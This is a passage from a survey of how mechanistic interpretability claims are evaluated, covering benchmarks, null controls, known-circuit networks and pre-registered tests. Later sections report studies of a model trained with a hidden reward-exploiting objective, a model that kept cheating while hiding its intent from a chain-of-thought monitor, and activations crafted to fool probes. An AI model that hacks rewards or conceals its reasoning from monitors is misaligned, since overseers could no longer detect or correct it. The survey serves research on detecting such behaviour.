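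*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading the activation from answering the question. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a second answers using only that reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 61%, against 42% for an Activation Oracle and 49% for the best earlier method. It also invented patients' names far less often when reconstructing clinical summaries.

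This design is intended to reconstruct the input text from an activation (text inversion), so it is judged by how much of the input it recovers. Readers can check the reconstructed text for errors, which is an advantage over a direct answer. But even a perfect score would show only what the activation preserves of the input, not what the model does with it.

### Agents that analyse circuits

Researchers have also begun to automate whole studies. The agent trained by reinforcement learning described earlier only selected a circuit's edges, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one that receives a circuit and works out what each component does.

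The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and starts with 20 example prompts. In each round it examines the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. It can patch activations, inspect attention, convert intermediate activations into likely next tokens and write its own prompts. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

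Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, with between 8 and 64 attention heads each. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with those in the original papers, and agreement was fairly high but rarely perfect. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass, did about as well. The comparison scored only the final explanations, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

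Some disagreements seemed to come from errors in the original papers. One paper describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Agreement is also weak evidence that an agent discovered anything. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object identification circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. Claude never mentioned during the analyses that it recognised this task. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For a second task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

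To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly rearranged ones:

(1 − α) · real result + α · rearranged result

Agreement with the published explanations hardly changed as noise rose to α = 0.7 but fell substantially beyond that, so memory alone can't explain the systems' performance. Agreement may have held at lower noise levels because Claude remembered the answer or because it recovered the pattern from the noisy results.

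### Swapping heads instead of comparing explanations

Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. They averaged the two resulting changes in next-token probabilities to get a distance between the heads.

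A standard clustering measure, the silhouette score, then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for the five circuits the researchers tested this way.

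| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so the score captures something that human researchers also found. In four of the five circuits, the systems' higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published groups. For Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

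The agent's best run beat the published groups on three circuits, but that run was the best of 15 clusterings. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose between runs, which would again favour groupings that happen to suit the 40 test prompts.

The score also evaluates only how the heads are grouped. Like a simulation score, it can be high when the explanation of the mechanism is wrong, because an agent could group the heads correctly but misdescribe what every group does. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

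## Proposals for criteria that are harder to meet without understanding

Most controls in interpretability began as checks for a fault that somebody had found in one method. Since 2020, several groups have proposed rules for interpretability claims in general. Each rule removes a choice that researchers could otherwise make to favour their own explanation, such as how to word the claim or which baseline to beat.

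### Falsifiable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their cases is the "sentiment neuron", which researchers found in a recurrent language model in 2017. Its value tracked whether a text was positive or negative, so the network seemed to store that information there. Two years later, another team ablated the neuron, and the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

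Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps, using neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function." No experiment can refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist. This is testable, but a few would probably exist by chance, and their existence doesn't show that they matter.
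3. If the network needs selective neurons for its accuracy, ablating them should lower its accuracy. This version names a cause, an experiment and an outcome.
4. Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies instead on directions spread over many neurons, deleting such a direction should do more damage than deleting single neurons.

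The last version compares two competing explanations and specifies in advance which result would favour each. This makes a disappointing result much harder to reinterpret. Writing the hypothesis this way takes almost no extra effort, but it carries a greater risk of being wrong in public.

A precise prediction can still come true for the wrong reason. Jiang's experiments with refitted probes showed that a single ablation measures how much the network depends on one copy of the information. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablating a neuron in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. In separate work, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that most of the selectivity was unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

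*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* judges later causal work to be better by this standard, though mostly only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also shows how a claim can pass every test on data that resembles the training data. Suppose that in a translation model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that determines whether the model writes "el" or "la" could represent either profession or gender. The model is biased if it chooses the gender from the profession, but only sentences that break the training pattern, such as ones about a female doctor, can show which of the two the neuron represents.

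### Tests against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the null control into a formal test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and records its score, then does the same with B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, p is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none of them matches the trained network. If seven do, p is 8/101 (about 0.08), which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

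The paper applied this test to linear probes on three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies, although the gap grew in later layers.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the probes read Pythia-160M's activations on the places' names. The randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, it could explain about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

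The sentiment result comes from 1,000 sentences and one kind of probe. The test measures only what training added to the information that random layers preserve, so the result doesn't mean that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech.

A researcher who adopts the test can no longer present beating chance alone as evidence of learned computation. The test also takes little compute for methods that analyse a finished network, because they don't require training a new one. But the researcher still chooses the null, and that choice can affect the result. In the geography example, randomising the embeddings too would probably have made the trained model look better by comparison, because the null model would have lost the geographic information learned in the place-name embeddings.

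When several explanations beat the null, the paper recommends using more discriminating interventions to choose between them. In its example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only one of the components reproduces the output perfectly when the other is fixed at 0. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between the two, because they are the same size.

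If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. This works because we know which interventions to try. Finding them in a large network, where a backup pathway may matter only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem. Until a test separates the candidates, the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit rather than choose one arbitrarily.

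### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers who already know how a network works can check whether wrong explanations pass a criterion. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation of the network. Miller and colleagues used such a network to show that the right circuit depends on the ablation method.

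The objection to compiled networks is that they look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, that the networks have no features in superposition, and that they use only a small part of their activations. A method might do well on them because everything irrelevant is exactly zero. The Tracr paper concedes that its networks lack realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

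Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow a known program. Their collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the network and trained with three losses:

1. The network must give the right answer.
2. When they patch an assigned component with its value from another input, the network's output must change as the program's output does.
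3. When they patch an unassigned component, the answer must stay the same.

The third loss is their addition to an earlier method. If the program computes 3x + 2, a network trained without this loss could do the computation in the assigned component while a second component adds x and a third subtracts it. The answer would be right, and patching the assigned component would have the right effect, but patching the second component alone would change the output. The "known" circuit would then leave out components that affect the answer.

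Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting networks had weight distributions much closer to those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's did. The networks also reacted more like ordinary ones when Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that a circuit search had rejected.

The objection still partly holds. The networks are tiny and perform one task each, so they have too few features to show superposition. The third loss also removes the kind of redundancy that makes real circuits hard to identify, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A method that fails on these networks has a serious problem, but success on them is weaker evidence about how it will do on large language models. Once the networks are public, a developer can also tune a method until it does well on them.

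### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many choices that earlier researchers made for themselves. It has four tasks and five models. Every prompt comes with predefined counterfactual prompts for patching, and the final test uses private data. For indirect object identification, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't occur in the public ones.

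The first of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods of finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards, so nobody can choose the size at which a method looks best. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, where 0 means no better than an empty circuit and 1 means the same average preference for the right answer as the full model. The benchmark has two scores:

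circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under the curve f(k)

circuit–model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and 1

Suppose f is 1.5 for half of the range of sizes and 0.5 for the other half. The CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but the CMD is 0.5. A higher CPR counts as better, even above 1. At that point the circuits, on average, favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on indirect object identification in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and suggest CMD for explaining how the model works.

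The fifth model is a network with a known circuit, built with Gupta and colleagues' approach. On this network, the score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a method ranks edges in the true circuit above other edges. The table compares this score with the CMD in GPT-2 small, for which lower values are better. Both columns are for indirect object identification.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | CMD in GPT-2 small |
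|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each edge gave the best faithfulness score (CMD) in GPT-2 small but recovered the known circuit in another network less well than random guessing. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Information flow routes, which compare the directions that components write and read, showed the reverse pattern. Because the two results come from different networks, they don't prove that the GPT-2 circuits are wrong, but they do show that a nearly perfect faithfulness score on one network is poor evidence that a method can recover a mechanism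 on another.

The second track tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a model's activations, and scores them mainly by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. All methods did poorly at finding the carry in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA over layers was 54% for DAS and 35% for swapping the whole activation.

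Later work on parasite features gives reason to doubt Mueller and colleagues' expectation that only genuine progress would beat these results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a subspace in the same model that steered sums the way a carry should, although removing it barely affected the model's addition. The benchmark accepts any invertible map, so a submission using such a subspace could apparently score well.

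The same worry arose in the first public competition on the benchmark. The organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team added non-linear steps to DAS training. One test requires methods to separate what Llama represents about a city's country, continent and language. With a simple non-linear step, the average IIA rose from 58% to 70% for country, from 75% to 84% for continent and from 63% to 72% for language. IIA didn't improve for the carry. The organisers warn that a non-linear map may learn the variable itself, and ask for more controls.

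A shared benchmark keeps researchers from choosing convenient prompts or metrics, but it doesn't limit how much of the task a learned map can do on its own.

Standard software can also limit researchers' choice of metrics. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that reports six diagnostics for each circuit. It doesn't rely on one faithfulness score because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods. However, researchers can still emphasize whichever of the six results looks best, unless they state beforehand which diagnostics the circuit has to pass.

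### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds in advance for a complete explanation of a small transformer. The network has two layers and 104,448 parameters, and it tracks nested brackets of three kinds. The explanation is a second network whose parts have documented roles.

| What the test compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
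| Output probabilities of the explanation and the network (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 1.74 times the threshold |
| Weights, after allowing for rearrangements that change nothing (squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patches (correlation) | above 0.99 | passed |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablations (correlation) | above 0.99 | passed |

McCann acknowledges that the three passes are trivial. The explanation is the trained network itself, rewritten in a simpler form and annotated, so the weights have to match. The predictions come from integrated gradients, which are mathematically guaranteed to add up to the effect of the ablation, apart from small numerical errors. The explanation missed the threshold on the only substantive test, the comparison of outputs.

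A harder test used the explanation to predict effects in networks from other training runs. After alignment, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below 0.99.

Without the threshold, a divergence of 0.000174 might have seemed excellent. The thresholds stayed in place, but other parts of the plan changed. McCann had originally intended to compile a separate program as the explanation and to predict effects with attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients. The compiler wasn't available, and the approximate predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks. McCann had good reasons for both changes, but together they meant that the explanation could no longer fail the tests.

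A plan should therefore specify the pass mark, how the researcher will build the explanation, and how they will calculate its predictions. It would also help to include a deliberately wrong explanation, because if it passes too, the test can't support the right one.

### Disclosure of causal assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a rule from economics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another state the assumptions under which their data support the claim. They want interpretability papers to do five things:

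1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, show how the conclusion would change without it or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

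For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway, which a large effect on the output can't establish.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that the rule is necessary. One person coded all of them. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed some. Five used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part.

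A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only the titles, abstracts and basic details. The coders often disagreed, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They don't present either figure as a precise estimate for the field.

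Lin and Liu do regard one result as secure, that none of the 30 papers has a section on assumptions. But an abstract can't show whether the full paper has such a section, so only the ten-paper audit is evidence for this, and they chose those ten papers deliberately, not at random. Some of their coding is also debatable. For example, they record no test of falsifiability in Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification, although that team searched for sets of attention heads that would violate its own completeness criterion and reported large gaps.

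The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A reader can't assess a causal claim without knowing what it assumes, and writing the assumptions down takes little effort. But a disclosure rule is easy to follow without thinking. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would paste in standard text, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail. Authors could also avoid the rule by replacing "causes" with a vaguer word.

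### Judging methods by their usefulness

All these proposals judge an explanation by how well it matches the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead recommend starting from a practical safety problem, choosing a proxy task that researchers can measure now and that should track progress on the problem, and trying simple methods first. Earlier that year, the team had reported that ordinary linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it deprioritized SAEs as a result.

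On this view, researchers can't define success by their own method's output. An SAE with excellent description scores does not count as a success if reading the model's answers solves the problem just as well.

Auditing games apply the idea to finding hidden faults. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit all but five of these errors. It exploited those five too, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

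Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective, using SAEs, prompt attacks and searches of the data. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not discover the objective.

A plausible story wasn't enough to win, because the organisers knew the answer. But the result is weak evidence of how much interpretability helped, since the losing team lacked both the training data and the weights, and either could explain the difference. A fairer test of the tools would give every team the data and only some of them the weights. Four teams and one model are also a small sample, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

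### Objections to proxy tasks

Better results on a proxy task may not mean progress on the problem it stands for. Suppose a team wants to detect deception and measures how well a probe distinguishes honest answers from lies that a model tells on instruction. The probe could score highly by detecting the instruction to lie. Raising the score further might then make the probe better at detecting instructions without helping it detect models that deceive on their own initiative. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

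Requiring a method to beat simple baselines may also reward intervention over understanding. For example, the knowledge-editing method ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Such an edit would pass a benchmark for edited facts, while an accurate account of where the model stores the fact might get no credit until someone used it to make an edit. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work.

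*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic view of explanations but argues that practical benchmarks need the same statistics as other tests. Without a null control and an estimate of uncertainty, a useless method can appear to help. This objection is the easiest to meet. It is harder to prevent proxies from drifting, but a team can limit the drift by reserving a second task that is closer to the real problem and checking whether improvements carry over to it.

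Pragmatists can reply that their mistakes are easier to discover. If a deception probe fails a realistic test, the failure is obvious, while a false account of a circuit can keep a high faithfulness score for years. This reply works best for problems that researchers can already reproduce. Researchers have no realistic test for failures that nobody has yet observed, and understanding the mechanism might be the only way to anticipate them.

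### Interpretability scores as training signals

Developers could also train a model to score well on an interpretability measure, for example by penalising it whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such tools *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), because it could make them useless for checking the model.

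Some of the evidence for the danger is indirect because it concerns written reasoning rather than activations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for showing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can find inputs that produce harmful answers with activations that a probe classifies as harmless.

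Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends this research as a normal part of safety work. A signal from inside the model could correct faults that its outputs don't reveal. But even if the training works, the score used in training is no longer independent evidence of success. Developers would need a different test that had no part in the training, and some reason to think the model hadn't learned to evade that test too.

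### A worked protocol: "this direction carries sentiment"

Suppose a researcher believes that a direction v in a 12-layer language model carries the sentiment of film reviews. "Carries" could mean that a probe can read sentiment from v or that the model uses v, so the claim needs to be more exact:

*When a review ends with "Overall, the film was", the last activation's value along v reflects the reviewer's judgement. Later layers use this value to choose between "great" and "terrible". Swapping it between a positive and a negative review has at least half the effect of swapping the whole activation.*

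The researcher calculates v as the difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews, scaled to length 1. The calculation doesn't involve the model's output, so v can't exploit a dormant pathway the way a trained direction can. The researcher uses one set of reviews to choose the layer and doesn't look at the test set until the plan is final. The test set contains different films, wording and templates.

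Testing every layer and choosing the best one makes a lucky pass more likely. If each of the 12 layers had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Every null run therefore has to repeat the search over layers and keep its best result.

| Freedom in the method | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best layer, or reading sentiment from words that any network preserves | Repeat the whole search on 99 copies with trained embeddings and random layers | Five or more copies separate the reviews as well as the trained model |
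| Confusing the judgement with positive or negative words | Test reviews in which the two disagree | The value along v follows the words |
| Counting any change in the output as success | Swap the whole activation, and move it equally far along 99 random directions | v has less than half the whole effect, or five or more random directions do as well |
| Overlooking other properties that v may share | Swap along directions for genre and length, calculated in the same way | They change the verdict as much as v does |
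| Relying on activity that normal inputs never produce | Limit later neurons to their usual ranges | The effect falls below half of the whole effect |
| Using a procedure that accepts anything | Apply it to two small networks, one built to use a sentiment direction at this point and one built to decide elsewhere | It accepts both |

The first row uses the p-value from the randomised networks. With 99 copies, four matches give a p-value of 5/100, which just meets the 5% level, and five give 6/100, which does not. The last row tests the procedure itself. If both networks pass, a pass on the language model is no evidence for the claim, though the claim could still be true.

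The plan also states its main assumption, that a swap along v leaves the model working normally. Limiting the later neurons only partly tests this, as Liu and Chen showed with their planted pathways.

The claim specifies how large the swap's effect should be, so an effect that is too small refutes the claim as written. Ablating v cannot refute it, because the model may hold a second copy of the same information.

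Suppose the whole swap changes the log odds of "great" over "terrible" by 4.0 on average, and the swap along v changes them by 2.8, or 70% of the whole effect. No swap along a random direction changes them by more than 0.3. Suppose also that the checks involving random copies, other properties and limits on later neurons reveal no problems.

The researcher then tests 100 reviews such as "Everyone promised me a brilliant, moving masterpiece. I left after half an hour." The model correctly continues every negative review with "terrible" and every positive one with "great". But in 80 of the 100, the value along v matches the tone of the individual words and contradicts the verdict. This refutes the claim that v carries the reviewer's judgement. The researcher may now suspect that v carries the tone of individual words, which usually influences the verdict, but has to test that claim on new reviews.
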